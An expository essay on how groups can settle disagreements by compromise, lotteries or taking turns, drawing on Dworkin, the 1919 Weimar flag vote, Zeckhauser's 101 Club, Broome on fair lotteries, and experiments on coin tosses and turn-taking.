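Dworkin concluded that people must care about a further ideal, which he called *integrity*. It requires a government to act on one coherent set of principles even when its citizens disagree about what those principles should be. To defend the checkerboard law, a government would have to claim that some women have a right to an abortion and others don't, based only on their year of birth. Dworkin compared his reasoning to that of the astronomers who inferred Neptune's existence from the movements of other planets before anyone had identified it.

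He accepted arbitrary lines where no principle is at stake, such as a city's ban on parking on alternate sides of a street on alternate days. A law can also fall between two camps' positions without being a checkerboard. Clark, a law professor, argues that many people believe both that women have a strong interest in deciding for themselves and that human life has value in itself. These people may prefer a time limit on abortion to any other rule, and the limit applies to every woman alike.

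In a critical article on Dworkin's theory of law, Westmoreland denies that integrity is the only possible ground for objecting to checkerboard laws. Ordinary ideas of justice seem to provide another. A woman born in an even year can complain that the state punishes her for something it allows her neighbour to do, and that nothing about them justifies the difference. Dworkin could answer that a total ban would treat her no better and her neighbour worse. But unequal treatment can be unjust even when equal treatment would leave nobody better off. If so, the objection does not depend on a separate ideal of integrity, and the disagreement is largely about which ideal explains it.

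Dworkin's preferences complicate the claim that a checkerboard is better than defeat. He considered a law that makes manufacturers pay for accidents even when they weren't at fault. He wrote that even if he thought such a law wrong in principle, he would rather apply it to the makers of both cars and washing machines than to only one of the two. He ranked the checkerboard version below both uniform laws, so his t for it is negative.

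If both sides rank a checkerboard law last, it is worse for everyone, and their preferences are reason enough to reject it. Anyone who calculated t from the number of abortions would miss this, because both sides also care how the state treats people. Dworkin relied on his readers' reactions, not a survey, and some people surely rank the options differently. Someone who believes that abortion is murder may well prefer a law that prevents half of all abortions to one that prevents none. If passing the checkerboard law is still wrong when both sides prefer it to losing outright, the reason must be something other than their preferences.

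The fact that both sides prefer a split to losing is therefore a weak argument for it. Even judged only by the number of abortions, where t is 1/2, the checkerboard law is no better for either side than a coin toss between a complete ban and no ban, and the toss would give the whole country one law.

### The flag of the Weimar Republic

In 1919, the National Assembly of the new German republic split the difference over the country's flag. *The Art of Compromising* (Gershkov, Kleiner and colleagues, 2019) describes the dispute and analyses the recorded votes. Black, white and red had been the colours of the German Empire since 1871, and North German merchant ships had flown them since 1867. Black, red and gold dated from the wars against Napoleon and stood for the revolution of 1848. The government proposed black-red-gold, the conservatives wanted to keep black-white-red, and the Independent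 Social Democrats, on the far left, wanted plain red.

Two parties in the governing coalition, the Catholic Centre Party and the liberal German Democratic Party, proposed the compromise. Both were divided on the question. The national colours would be black-red-gold, but merchant ships would fly black-white-red with black-red-gold in the corner.

On 3 July, the Assembly took the proposals one at a time, starting with the one furthest from the government's. Plain red lost. Black-white-red lost by 190 votes to 111. The compromise then passed by 211 votes to 90, so black-red-gold on its own never came to a vote. The 292 members who voted yes or no on both black-white-red and the compromise divided as follows:

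| Party | Yes to both | Only black-white-red | Only the compromise | No to both |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Social Democrats | 0 | 0 | 106 | 0 |
| Centre Party | 10 | 1 | 49 | 0 |
| German Democratic Party | 21 | 19 | 14 | 0 |
| Two conservative parties | 1 | 49 | 0 | 0 |
| Independent Social Democrats | 0 | 0 | 0 | 18 |
| Others | 0 | 0 | 3 | 1 |

The compromise was probably the first choice of most Centre Party members, since they voted for it and against black-white-red, and their party had helped to propose it. Gershkov and colleagues think that most Social Democrats had wanted black-red-gold but changed their minds when they saw more than a hundred votes for the old black-white-red. If the Social Democrats had voted against the compromise, it would have failed, and black-red-gold would probably have won.

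The strongest objectors were the 69 members who voted for black-white-red and then against the compromise, even though it would have kept their colours at sea and the likely alternative was black-red-gold everywhere. Gershkov and colleagues suggest, in what they call a speculative explanation, that these members expected the proposal to pass without them and wanted to show voters that they would never compromise on the flag. The votes would also fit a ranking like Dworkin's, in which a split flag is worse than the other side's flag.

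How popular the compromise was depends on which explanation is right. Gershkov and colleagues think it was probably the *Condorcet winner*, meaning it would have beaten each of the other flags in a head-to-head vote. A rough count from the table supports them. The compromise would have beaten black-white-red with the votes of those who had just rejected that flag. Against black-red-gold, it could have won the votes of the 101 supporters of black-white-red and the 63 Centre and Democratic members who voted only for the compromise. That would have been a majority, 164 of 292, even if every Social Democrat preferred black-red-gold. But if the 69 objectors also preferred black-red-gold, the compromise would have had only 95 votes.

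The compromise became Article 3 of the constitution, but it didn't end the quarrel. The coalition lost heavily in the election of June 1920, and the parties that had opposed the compromise grew, although voters had plenty of other reasons to punish the government after the lost war. In 1926, Chancellor Hans Luther agreed to let embassies and commercial missions outside Europe give black-white-red a more equal place beside black-red-gold. Social Democrats and much of the public saw this as an attack on the constitution, and Luther had to resign. The Nazis restored black-white-red as the national colours soon after taking power in 1933. After the Second World War, both German states went back to black-red-gold.

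### When there is no middle ground to state

The German parties could at least write down a compromise. George and Ozaki (2025) proved in *On Middle Grounds for Preference Statements* that people's stated preferences may have several incompatible middle grounds, or none. They use "middle ground" to mean a set of statements people could agree on, not an option a group could carry out.

One example comes from the Moral Machine experiment, which asked people whom a car should save in an accident. One person would save one adult and four children rather than two adults, three children and three dogs, and another would do the opposite. Without the dogs, both might accept that saving one adult and four children is at least as good as saving two adults and three children.

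In George and Ozaki's model, people compare options feature by feature, in order of importance, and may ignore some features altogether. Having more of a feature is never worse. If people's statements are compatible, the middle ground simply combines them. If they conflict, a middle ground has to meet these conditions:

- The statements in it are consistent with one another and are not true of every possible set of preferences.
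- Each statement follows from what at least one person has said.
- Each statement is compatible with every single statement that anyone has made.
- No stronger set of statements also meets these conditions.

Suppose Ines and Jon are looking for a flat. Ines prefers a balcony to a garden and a lift to a parking space, and Jon has the opposite preference in both cases. Ines's preferences imply that a flat with a balcony and a lift is better than one with a garden and a parking space. This statement is compatible with each of Jon's preferences on its own. For example, someone who cared most about having a lift could agree with it and still prefer a garden to a balcony. The statement can therefore be part of a middle ground. By the same reasoning, so can its opposite, which Jon's preferences imply.

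This is an odd middle ground because it ranks one person's favourite package above the other's. The definition allows this ranking because it only requires checking each statement against Jon's preferences one at a time. Jon would reject the statement if he considered both preferences together.

George and Ozaki use only two features to show that a middle ground may not exist. Suppose Ines now says that a flat with just a balcony is at least as good as one with both a balcony and a garden. In their model, this means she doesn't care about gardens at all. Jon says that a flat with just a garden is at least as good as one with both, so he doesn't care about balconies. Everything that follows from Ines's statement, apart from what is true of everyone, contradicts Jon's, and vice versa. For instance, she must think a balcony alone is better than a garden alone, and he must think the reverse.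 There is no middle ground between their statements, but they could still rent a flat with a balcony and a garden, which neither of them ranks below any other.

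## When a lottery is better for everyone than the middle

A middle option can be available and harmless and still be a poor choice. Zeckhauser (1969), in *Majority Rule with Lotteries on Alternatives*, describes the 101 Club, which has to choose one entertainment for all its members. Fifty love football, fifty love ballet, and one loves musical comedy. The football and ballet fans all think a musical is only slightly better than the other group's favorite.

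If the club votes on two entertainments at a time, the musical wins. The ballet fans and the musical lover vote for it over football, and the football fans and the musical lover vote for it over ballet, so it wins both contests 51 to 50. The other hundred members then get an entertainment they barely prefer to their last choice. If t is 0.1 for each of them, the musical is worth 0.1 to them and a coin toss between football and ballet is worth 0.5. In a vote, the toss would beat the musical 100 to 1.

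The musical is worse for everyone except the one member whose favourite it is. It would be worse for everyone if that member resigned and the two halves of the club still settled on a musical as a compromise.

The vote goes wrong because ballots, like the couple's rankings of restaurants, don't show how strongly anyone feels. The musical would win by the same margins if t were 0.9. Zeckhauser suspected that elections can fail in the same way, and that the centre can win even when the left and the right would both prefer a gamble between their own candidates. He imagined two parties in a race for mayor agreeing to toss a coin between Smith and Jones because neither wanted Brown.

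### How much chance each side needs

Suppose a football fan values the musical at t₁ and a ballet fan values it at t₂. Someone offers them a lottery that picks football with probability p and ballet otherwise. The football fan prefers this to the musical if p is above t₁. The ballet fan prefers it if 1 − p is above t₂, which means that p must be below 1 − t₂. Some value of p satisfies them both exactly when t₁ is less than 1 − t₂, or

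t₁ + t₂ < 1.

Each t is the smallest chance of getting their favourite that a person would accept in place of the middle. If the two values of t add up to less than 100 per cent, a lottery can give both people the chance they require, with some probability left over.

The test adds numbers from different people, which the Caesar and Bibulus example showed to be risky. It is safe here because both numbers are probabilities, which don't depend on the units used to measure anyone's utility.

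Zeckhauser works through two cases, giving the utilities on a scale from 0 to 100. On the scale from 0 to 1 they are:

| Value of the middle to the left's supporter | Value of the middle to the right's supporter | Chance of "left" the left's supporter needs | Chance of "left" the right's supporter accepts | Lotteries both prefer to the middle |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.70 | 0.60 | above 0.70 | below 0.40 | None |
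| 0.40 | 0.20 | above 0.40 | below 0.80 | Any chance of "left" between 0.40 and 0.80 |

In the bottom row, a 60 per cent chance of "left" is worth 0.6 to one person and 0.4 to the other, so each is 0.2 better off than with the middle.

A lottery may need unequal odds to beat the middle for both people. If t is 0.7 for one person and 0.2 for the other, the sum is 0.9, so some lottery must beat the middle. But the person with t = 0.7 would refuse a fair toss, which is worth only 0.5 to them. A 75 per cent chance of that person's favourite is better for both, because it is worth 0.75 to them and 0.25 to the other person. Whoever likes the middle more gets the better odds, because they give up more by leaving it. This gives people a reason to exaggerate how much they like the middle, so finding out t is a separate problem.

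An efficient lottery leaves the musical out whenever the values the two people place on it, t₁ and t₂, add up to less than 1. Echenique and Núñez show this for the case where both values are below 1/2. If a lottery gives the musical some chance, dividing that chance equally between football and ballet makes both people better off. For every two percentage points of the musical they lose, each gains one point of their favourite, which is worth more to them. When the values are 0.7 and 0.2, an equal division doesn't work, but a three-to-one division in favour of the person with the higher value does.

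The couple with the thermostat should not toss a coin, because their values of t add up to 1.5. Ana and Ben's values for the middle of the river add up to −49, so almost anything would be better, including letting either of them choose. In a larger group with two camps, a lottery is better than the middle for everyone if the highest t in one camp and the highest t in the other add up to less than 1.

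The same test works for people who dislike gambling. It requires only that each person prefers a higher chance of their favourite to a lower one, and states t by comparing the middle with real gambles. If their dislike of chance raises t far enough, the lottery fails the test, as it should for people who would hate it.

### Filling the dent

On a graph with the football fan's utility on the horizontal axis and the ballet fan's on the vertical axis, football is the point (1, 0) and ballet is the point (0, 1). A lottery with probability p of football gives the two fans expected utilities of p and 1 − p, so all the lotteries between football and ballet lie on the straight line joining those points, where the two utilities sum to 1.

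A musical worth 0.4 to one fan and 0.2 to the other lies below the straight line between football and ballet, so a path from football to ballet through the musical dents towards the corner where both fans get nothing. Lotteries between football and ballet fill in the dent, because they make every point on the line available. They can't reach a musical worth 0.7 and 0.6, which lies beyond the line. The options and all their lotteries together form a convex set even when the options alone don't, and economists call this filling-in *convexification*.

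If Ana and Ben toss a coin to choose between their favourite courses down the river, each has an even chance of getting 10 or 6, an average of 8. The canoe still has to go one way or the other, but before the toss they are both as well off as if they could paddle straight through.

John Nash's theory of bargaining, published in 1950, assumes that the parties can agree on lotteries. *The Bargaining Problem Without Convexity* (Conley and Wilkie, 1989) defines a bargaining problem as the set of utilities the parties can reach by cooperating, together with the utilities they get if they fail to agree. Allowing lotteries makes that set convex, which ensures that only one point in it has the highest product of gains, the quantity Nash's rule maximises.

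Without lotteries, the rule may have no single answer. Suppose Ana and Ben want to stay well clear of the rock, so they consider only their two favourite courses. If they can't agree, they turn back and get 5 each. Compared with turning back, Ana gains 5 and Ben gains 1 on the left, and the gains are reversed on the right, so the product of their gains is 5 either way. With a fair toss, each gains 3 on average, and the product is 9, higher than for any other lottery.

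Economists who study bargaining without lotteries have had to accept rules that name several tied options, break ties in favour of one party, or treat the parties alike but give an inefficient result. *Bargaining with non-convexities* (2015) models the talks themselves. In its model, if the parties use strategies that don't depend on the history of the talks, and no party can do better by changing its own, they settle on a definite option and never randomise, even where randomising would be better for all of them. If real negotiators behave similarly, two sides could talk for a long time without considering a coin toss, and a mediator might help by suggesting one.

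### Why the club can't find the toss by voting

Zeckhauser shows that the obvious reform for the 101 Club, putting the coin toss on the ballot, creates a new problem. Suppose the musical lover prefers ballet to football.

| Vote | Winner | Votes for the winner | Votes against |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Coin toss or musical | Coin toss, 100 to 1 | All football and ballet fans | The musical lover |
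| Ballet or coin toss | Ballet, 51 to 50 | Ballet fans and the musical lover | Football fans |
| Musical or ballet | Musical, 51 to 50 | Football fans and the musical lover | Ballet fans |

The toss beats the musical, ballet beats the toss, and the musical beats ballet. If the club votes on two of the three and then puts the winner against the third, the third always wins. Whoever sets the agenda can therefore choose the outcome. If the musical lover preferred football to ballet, football would replace ballet in the cycle.

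Anyone who prefers ballet to football also prefers ballet to a gamble between the two, so whichever would win a vote between them also beats the gamble. The same is true of a lottery over three options, because voters can compare one option with a lottery over the other two, and whichever wins that vote also beats the three-way lottery. Leaving ties aside, only a sure option, one that involves no chance, can therefore beat every alternative. If a lottery beats the option that wins every vote against the other sure options, then no option or lottery beats all the others.

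Larger groups are also rarely as uniform as the club. Zeckhauser's method for them is to count, for every probability of football, the people who would prefer that gamble to the musical, and see whether any count reaches a majority. Checking only the fair coin is not enough. Suppose that 20 football fans and 20 ballet fans value the musical at 0.1, while the other 30 on each side value it at 0.8. A fair toss gets only 40 votes. But a lottery with an 85 per cent chance of football gets 70, from all 50 football fans and the 20 ballet fans who prefer a 15 per cent chance of ballet to the musical. That lottery beats the musical by 70 votes to 31, although football for certain would lose to the musical by one vote.

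The lottery with 70 votes is bad for the 31 who lose, so majority support for a lottery is much weaker evidence than passing the test for two sides. In the club as Zeckhauser describes it, a lottery can beat the musical unless the fans' tastes change. If football fans found ballet horrible, ballet fans found football horrible, and both found musicals merely dull, t would be high on both sides and neither would prefer a lottery to the musical.

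None of this is an objection to two people tossing a coin. The cycle can occur only if a majority can overrule someone. When two people must both agree to every change, each change raises the utility of both, so they can never return to where they started.

### What the loser can object

The toss leaves one side with nothing, while the musical would have given both something. A person who cares about how things turn out, as well as the odds beforehand, may hold this against the lottery. How much weight it deserves depends on t, which is what the loser gives up. At t = 0.1 the loser gives up very little, since the musical would have left them almost as badly off. At t = 0.45 the toss still passes the test, but it offers an average gain of only 0.05 and leaves the loser 0.45 worse off than the musical would have. In that case, a mother who will spend the afternoon with her two children might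 reasonably pick the middle to avoid disappointing one of them, even if both would rather toss.

If the parties would resent an unequal result, their answers should already reflect that. Someone who would hate losing to a friend will demand better odds before giving up the middle.

A more practical worry is that the losing side won't accept the result, which the club's own voting rule makes likely. If ballet wins the toss, the football fans and the musical lover have 51 votes for switching to the musical, and if football wins, the ballet fans and the musical lover have as many. Either result would lose a second vote, so the club has to commit to the result before the toss, for example by asking an outsider to toss the coin and buy the tickets at once.

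The strength of the commitment needed depends on what the loser could gain by breaking the agreement. If a football fan can only force a return to the musical, they gain t by breaking it, and a small deposit would deter them. A parent who has lost a toss for custody but still has the child in the house could gain much more by refusing to comply, and few deposits would be large enough to prevent that.

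Some losses are also permanent. Suppose a county wants a large reservoir that would flood a family's farm, the family wants none, and the middle option is a small reservoir that spares the farmhouse. The family might value the middle at 0.98, and would then accept a lottery only if it gave them more than a 98 per cent chance of keeping the whole farm. A lottery could pass the test only if the county valued the small reservoir below 0.02. So most lotteries in which one party risks ruin already fail the test.

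The sum can still leave people out, because it includes only those who state a t, and not the children who would have inherited the farm. It is also misleading if people value the middle as though it were final. The county can enlarge a small reservoir later but can't easily restore a flooded farm, and the chance to revise the decision is worth something. Anyone who forgets this will set t too low and accept a lottery too readily.

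### Equal claims

The argument for the lottery so far is that both sides would prefer it. The British philosopher John Broome gives another argument, which applies even when a third person makes the choice. He distinguishes between claims and other reasons for giving somebody a good. A patient who needs a kidney has a claim to it, meaning that we owe it to her. If she is also a surgeon who would go on to save others, that is a reason to give her the kidney, but it isn't part of her claim. Broome thinks fairness requires satisfying people's claims in proportion to how strong those claims are.

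Suppose two patients have equal claims to one kidney. Giving it to neither would treat their claims equally but waste the kidney. Giving it to one outright would satisfy one claim completely and the other not at all. A lottery gives each patient an equal chance, which Broome regards as partially satisfying each claim, and somebody still gets the kidney. This would explain why a patient passed over without a lottery has a complaint even if there was no better choice. Peter Diamond objected to adding up utilities for a similar reason, since the total is the same with or without the lottery.

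Broome argues that giving both patients an equal chance of the kidney is fairer than giving one of them no chance. A chance can seem an odd way to satisfy a claim, because the patient who loses the draw is no healthier for having been in it, and Broome doesn't say that the lottery removes all the unfairness. He also treats fairness as one consideration among several, which could be outweighed if the transplant were far more likely to succeed in one patient.

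On Broome's account, the coin toss in the 101 Club may be unfair. If all the members pay the same subscription, the musical lover presumably has the same claim as anyone else, yet the toss gives them no chance of a musical. The club could instead draw one member's name and let that person choose. Football and ballet would then each have 50 chances in 101, and the musical would have one. To a fan with t = 0.1, this draw is worth about 0.496, against 0.5 for the toss. Including the musical lover would leave the two camps only very slightly worse off, and is probably worth it.

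### When equal chances are wasteful

In the club, everybody shares one result. When people draw lots for separate prizes, equal chances can leave all of them worse off than they need be. Dillenberger and Segal (2024), in *Allocation Mechanisms with Mixture-Averse Preferences*, consider ten thousand children and ten schools with a thousand places each. If each school is the favourite of exactly a thousand families, giving every child a 10 per cent chance of each school looks as fair as possible but is wasteful, because everyone could have their first choice.

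The waste is harder to see when all the families rank the schools in the same order. Suppose two families both prefer school A to B and B to C, and each has a one-third chance of each school. One family values B at 0.9 on its own scale, where C is 0 and A is 1, and the other values it at 0.3. If the second family gives 30 percentage points of its chance of B to the first, and receives 18 points of A and 12 points of C in return, the first family gains 0.27 from B and loses 0.18 from A. The second gains 0.18 from A and loses 0.09 from B. Each is 0.09 better off, and their combined chance of each school is unchanged.

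Dillenberger and Segal prove that two people can make a trade like this whenever they both maximise expected utility, both have some chance of the same three prizes, and value the middle prize differently (that is, their values of t differ). If all the families had identical preferences and maximised expected utility, they would have nothing to trade and the equal lottery would be efficient.

Their main result concerns people who dislike having many possibilities open. Such a person might like two lotteries equally but like a coin toss between them less than either one. This can happen when people have to prepare for what might come. A family that knows its child will go to one of two schools can look for a flat convenient for both, but with ten possible schools, looking for a flat convenient for all of them is hopeless.

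For people like this, the equal lottery is never efficient, even if they are all alike. An efficient arrangement gives nearly everyone a lottery over at most two schools. With ten schools, at most 120 of the ten thousand children could have a chance at more than two.

Identical families must then get different lotteries. One might get a lottery between the best school and the worst, and another a lottery between two middling ones. Dillenberger and Segal show that when everyone has the same preferences, the lotteries can always be chosen to be equally attractive, which may be equal enough to meet Broome's standard.

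A suspicious parent might also want to draw lots to decide who gets which lottery. That extra draw does no harm to people who think about one stage at a time. For people who combine the probabilities from both stages, it makes all ten schools possible again and undoes the gain. It is uncertain how many people dislike mixtures in this way. Dillenberger and Segal describe the experimental evidence as mixed, with some studies finding that people avoid randomisation and others that they seek it. The trade between the two families doesn't depend on how common this dislike is.

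### Whether people will accept a coin

Courts and sports officials have been wary of deciding things by coin toss. Keren and Teigen (2010), in *Decisions by coin toss*, mention a Michigan judge who let a coin toss settle which of two separated parents would have their daughters at Christmas, and whom the state's supreme court publicly reprimanded for it. In 1968, Italy reached the final of the European football championship by winning a coin toss against the Soviet Union, and football's authorities disliked this so much that they introduced penalty shoot-outs. In a Swiss survey about where to put nuclear waste, only 26 per cent of people found a lottery acceptable.

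Keren and Teigen ran ten experiments, mostly with Dutch students, to find out how strongly people dislike deciding by coin toss. In the basic story, a car crash injures a woman of 69 and a man of 32, and the hospital has one free place in intensive care. The crash was his fault, but he has longer to live. One doctor would save the woman, another would save the man, and a third thinks the arguments are equally strong. Some participants said which doctor they agreed with. Others had to choose between saving the woman, saving the man and tossing a coin. Other groups answered the same two kinds of question about different disputes.

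| Dispute | Judged the arguments equal | Chose the coin |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One place in intensive care | 59% | 17% |
| The same, when asked what was fairest | 76% | 36% |
| One kidney, two patients | 53% | 26% |
| Whose name goes first on an article | 42% | 30% |
| An evening at the theatre or a concert | 42% | 52% |

When lives were at stake, far more people thought the arguments were balanced than would toss a coin. For the article and the evening out, the differences were small enough to be due to chance. About 30 per cent chose the coin whether the stakes were certain death or a lower chance of survival.

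Keren and Teigen treat the gap as an inconsistency. It is a peculiar one, because a participant who thinks the arguments are equal and then saves the young man has also chosen arbitrarily. By Broome's standard this is worse than tossing a coin, because it gives the woman no chance.

Several changes made the coin more acceptable. When the story stressed that neither doctor would give way, 48 per cent chose it, compared with 23 per cent otherwise. When the doctor in the kidney story was distantly related to one of the patients, the coin's average rating rose from 3.7 to 5.5 on a scale from 0 to 10. The wording mattered more than either. Thirty per cent accepted the option when it was to "toss a coin", 67 per cent when it was to "use a random device", and 78 per cent when it was to give both victims "an equal chance". Some of those people may have been endorsing equality without thinking about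 how a hospital would achieve it.

These were imaginary cases, and the participants had nothing to lose. Bouacida and Foucart (2025), in *Rituals of Reason*, used real money. Participants chose a procedure for paying a bonus to half of their group. One procedure was openly a lottery, in which people won by matching odd and even digits in the next day's draw of an American state lottery. Each participant compared it with one of three alternatives:

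- a tournament of rock, paper, scissors, with all the moves fixed in advance
- a contest to guess which paintings one of the researchers preferred
- a deliberately baffling calculation based on a time of day

All of them paid half the group, and participants' expectations of winning had no correlation with whether they won.

In the 2021 experiment, with 1,324 people recruited online, 62 per cent preferred rock, paper, scissors to the lottery and 60 per cent preferred the paintings, but only 43 per cent preferred the baffling calculation. In 2023, Bouacida and Foucart repeated two of the comparisons with a representative sample of 577 Americans. Of these, 78 per cent preferred rock, paper, scissors and 56 per cent preferred the calculation. Optimism explains only part of these preferences. Even among those who expected to win the lottery and lose at rock, paper, scissors, 63 per cent chose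 the game.

Participants in the 2023 experiment also stated the smallest payment they would accept to switch procedures. Bouacida and Foucart report averages of 1.41 dollars for those who had chosen rock, paper, scissors and 1.39 dollars for those who had chosen the lottery. An even chance of the two-dollar bonus is worth only one dollar on average, so it is hard to believe that these were the true minimums. Many people may have asked for more than they would have accepted.

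Neither set of experiments offered people the 101 Club's choice between a lottery and a middle option that nearly everyone dislikes. Someone who dislikes deciding by coin can still prefer it to seeing a musical. The closest case is the evening at the theatre or a concert, where about half chose the coin although nothing was wrong with either outing.

People who object to a coin toss can often get the same odds in another form. Two friends can play rock, paper, scissors, which is about as unpredictable and evidently more popular. Letting people choose their own numbers also helps. In the 2021 experiment, the share who voted for the lottery rose from 39 to 50 per cent when they could pick their own odd and even digits, though their picks couldn't improve their chances. Resistance can be harder to overcome in public life. Bouacida and Foucart note that French-speaking Belgium began drawing lots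 for places at oversubscribed high schools in 2009 and gave up after a year, once parents and newspapers had started calling it the "lottery law".

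## Taking turns, and how often to switch

*Battle of the Sexes*, a parent's post on the forum LessWrong, describes how one family chooses the film they watch together every Friday. They used to argue about it and often compromised on one that nobody much liked. Now they take turns showing each other films they love.

If two people take turns, and one of them gets their favourite on a share q of the occasions and the other side's favourite on the rest, the arrangement is worth q to that person on average, the same as a lottery that gives them their favourite with probability q. The test for a single lottery therefore applies to taking turns too. When the two people's values of t add up to less than 1, some division of the occasions is better for both than having the middle every time, though the shares, like the odds of a lottery, may have to be unequal.

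Taking turns also spares everyone the risk of losing outright, but it works in fewer cases than a lottery. The decision has to come up again, and each choice has to be reversible, which rules out flooding a farm, for example. Switching can't take too much money or effort. And whoever gets their way first has to give way later, when they may no longer want to.

### What a turn is worth

Suppose neither Clara nor Dora, the sisters who inherited a piano, can afford to settle the matter with a payment. They can take turns keeping the piano for a year, or leave it with an aunt who lives halfway between them. To each sister, a year is worth 1 with the piano in her own home, 0 with it in her sister's, and 0.48 with it in the aunt's.

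The piano is old, and each year there is a one-in-ten chance that it won't last to the next. Having it next year is therefore worth only 0.9 as much as having it this year, and having it the year after that is worth 0.81 as much. Economists call the 0.9 the *discount factor*, d. Impatience also lowers d.

If Clara goes first, she has the piano in years 1, 3, 5 and so on, which gives her

1 + d² + d⁴ + … = 1/(1 − d²).

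Having the piano every year would give her 1/(1 − d). Dividing her total from alternating by this puts alternation back on the scale from 0 to 1. Clara gets 1/(1 + d), and Dora, whose turns each come a year later, gets d/(1 + d). Lau and Mui (2011), in *Using turn taking to achieve intertemporal cooperation and symmetry*, use the same sums for turns of any value.

At d = 0.9, Clara's share is 0.526 and Dora's is 0.474. Leaving the piano with the aunt is worth 0.48 to each of them, so Clara prefers taking turns and Dora doesn't. If they toss a coin to decide who goes first, each expects 0.5, and both prefer taking turns. The sister who loses the toss will be worse off than with the aunt, but only by 0.006. If they had tossed for permanent ownership, the loser would have been worse off by 0.48.

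Uneven turns can also compensate the person who goes second. Lau and Mui describe a scheme by the economist Bhaskar in which the person who is behind keeps getting the good turn until their discounted total overtakes the other's. For the sisters, the order would begin Clara, Dora, Dora, Clara, Dora, Clara, Clara. Lau and Mui's calculations suggest only a modest gain over simple alternation, and people in experiments usually switch after every turn.

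### Longer turns when switching is costly

Moving a piano costs money, and it needs tuning afterwards. Suppose a year with the piano is worth 1 to each sister, and each move takes away 0.1 from both of them. Moving it every year then lowers the average value of taking turns from 0.5 to 0.41, and both sisters would do better to leave it with the aunt.

They can move less often by taking longer turns. With turns of k years, the sister who goes first gets 1/(1 + dᵏ) and the other gets dᵏ/(1 + dᵏ), before accounting for moves. Moving reduces each sister's payoff by 0.1 × (1 − d)dᵏ/(1 − dᵏ).

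| Length of turn | Sister who goes first | Sister who goes second | Average, before the toss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 year | 0.436 | 0.384 | 0.410 |
| 2 years | 0.510 | 0.405 | 0.457 |
| 4 years | 0.585 | 0.377 | 0.481 |
| 10 years | 0.736 | 0.253 | 0.495 |
| Never switching | 1 | 0 | 0.500 |

Turns of four years or more beat the aunt's house on average. Before the toss, the best arrangement is never to move the piano, which amounts to a lottery for it. But the longer the turns, the more the sister who loses the toss has to regret. With four-year turns, she expects 0.377 and would much rather have left the piano with the aunt. Two-year turns are best for her, but even they give her only 0.405. At this cost of moving, there is no turn length that both sisters would still prefer to the aunt's house after the toss.

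### Turns that are too short

In other disputes, people switch so often that taking turns has the same result as averaging. Suppose Ana and Ben are ten strokes upstream of the rock and directly in line with its centre. Each stroke moves the canoe 0.2 to the left or 0.2 to the right, and they clear the rock if they are at least 1 to either side of its centre after the tenth stroke.

If all ten strokes go left, the canoe ends up 2 off centre, on Ana's favourite course. If Ana and Ben alternate strokes, each left stroke cancels a right one, so after ten strokes the canoe is back on the centre line and hits the rock, as it would if they averaged their steering angles. Taking turns of five strokes each leads to the same place.

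Tossing a coin before every stroke is hardly better. The canoe gets 1 off centre only if at least eight of the ten strokes go the same way, since seven to one side and three to the other leave it 0.8 off. Ten tosses can fall in 1,024 ways. Of these, 45 have exactly eight strokes to the left, 10 have nine and 1 has ten, making 56, and there are another 56 for the right. The canoe therefore clears the rock in 112 of the 1,024 cases, or about 11 per cent, whereas a single toss that decides all ten strokes gets it past every time.

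A single toss and a toss at every stroke are both fair, and over many trips both would send the canoe left as often as right. But a single toss chooses between two routes that both get past the rock, while a toss at every stroke mixes the routes together. Ana and Ben should therefore alternate between whole plans. They can go left on today's trip and right on tomorrow's, but within a trip they have to stick to one side at least until they have passed the rock.

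The same goes for the two villages that each want a bridge. Suppose the county now has half the cost of a bridge to spend every year. If it gives the money to each village in alternate years, the first bridge opens after three years and the second after four. If it finishes one bridge before starting the other, the first opens after two years and the second still opens after four. Even the village that gets its bridge second can use the other one a year earlier.

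### Why anyone gives up a good turn

Lau and Mui collect examples of people who take turns without being made to. Turkish fishermen rotate the best spots, farmers in Spain and the Philippines take turns with irrigation water, and soldiers take turns walking at the front of a patrol. The fishing case shows why such arrangements can break down. Two fishermen choose between a good spot and a bad one. Each keeps what he catches if they go to different spots, but they split the catch if they go to the same one.

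Let the good spot be worth h fish and the bad spot l, with h more than twice l. A fisherman whose turn it is at the bad spot could go to the good one instead and catch h/2 today, which is more than l. The risk is that the other man then stops giving way, and both of them crowd into the good spot from then on. Yielding is worth (l + dh)/(1 − d²) in the long run, and grabbing is worth (h/2)/(1 − d). The first is larger when

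d > 1 − 2l/h.

With 98 fish in the good spot and 42 in the bad one, d only has to be above 1/7, but with 120 and 20 it has to be above 2/3. The total is 140 fish in both cases, but turn-taking is harder to keep up when the bad turn is very bad.

Ana and Ben have less reason to cheat. If Ben insists on the right when it is Ana's turn to choose, they hit the rock and he gains nothing. Lau and Mui show that if giving way leaves a party better off that same day than a clash would, turn-taking can last however little the parties care about the future.

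They still have to decide who goes first. *Normative conflict and history dependence* reports that up to 60 per cent of pairs in past experiments failed to coordinate in single encounters of this kind. Lau and Mui model two people who can't talk. Each insists with probability p until one insists while the other gives way, and from then on they alternate. The chance of this in any round is 2p(1 − p), so it takes 1/(2p(1 − p)) rounds on average, which is 2 rounds if p is 1/2 and about 3 if p is 0.8. When giving way is worse than a clash, as it is for the fishermen, a bigger gap between the good turn and the bad one makes people insist more often and wait longer. People who can talk can avoid the wait by tossing a coin.

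### Turn-taking in the laboratory

In *Learning, Teaching, and Turn Taking in the Repeated Assignment Game*, Cason, Lau and Mui (2012) had 192 students in Hong Kong play the fishing game for money, using the two sets of numbers above. Each student played seven matches, each with a different partner, and partners could not communicate. After every round, the experimenter rolled a ten-sided die, and the match ended if it came up 0. This made d about 0.9, high enough in theory for turn-taking to hold in both versions.

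Among matches that lasted more than four rounds, 40 per cent of pairs took turns when the bad spot was worth 42, and 19 per cent did so when it was worth 20. Most of the others went to the good spot round after round. The risk of giving way first probably explains much of the difference. A player who gives way while the other insists loses 7 in the first version and 40 in the second.

Experience mattered more than the stakes:

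| Had they taken turns in an earlier match? | Took turns, bad spot worth 42 | Took turns, bad spot worth 20 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Neither player | 20% | 7% |
| One player | 28% | 24% |
| Both players | 100% | 100% |

Part of this effect may be due to who the students were, because those willing to take turns are more likely to have done it before. But the students also seem to have taught one another. In successful pairs where only one player had experience, that player started the alternation in 29 of 42 cases. Usually one player gave way in the first round and the other returned the favour in the second. In the first version, one student alternated for 11 rounds while their partner kept going to the good spot. The partner began to give way only after the student had apparently given up.

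Once pairs had started taking turns, they rarely stopped. Pairs established a pattern of alternation and then abandoned it in only 9 of the 664 matches. It probably helped that Cason and colleagues never told the students which round would be the last.

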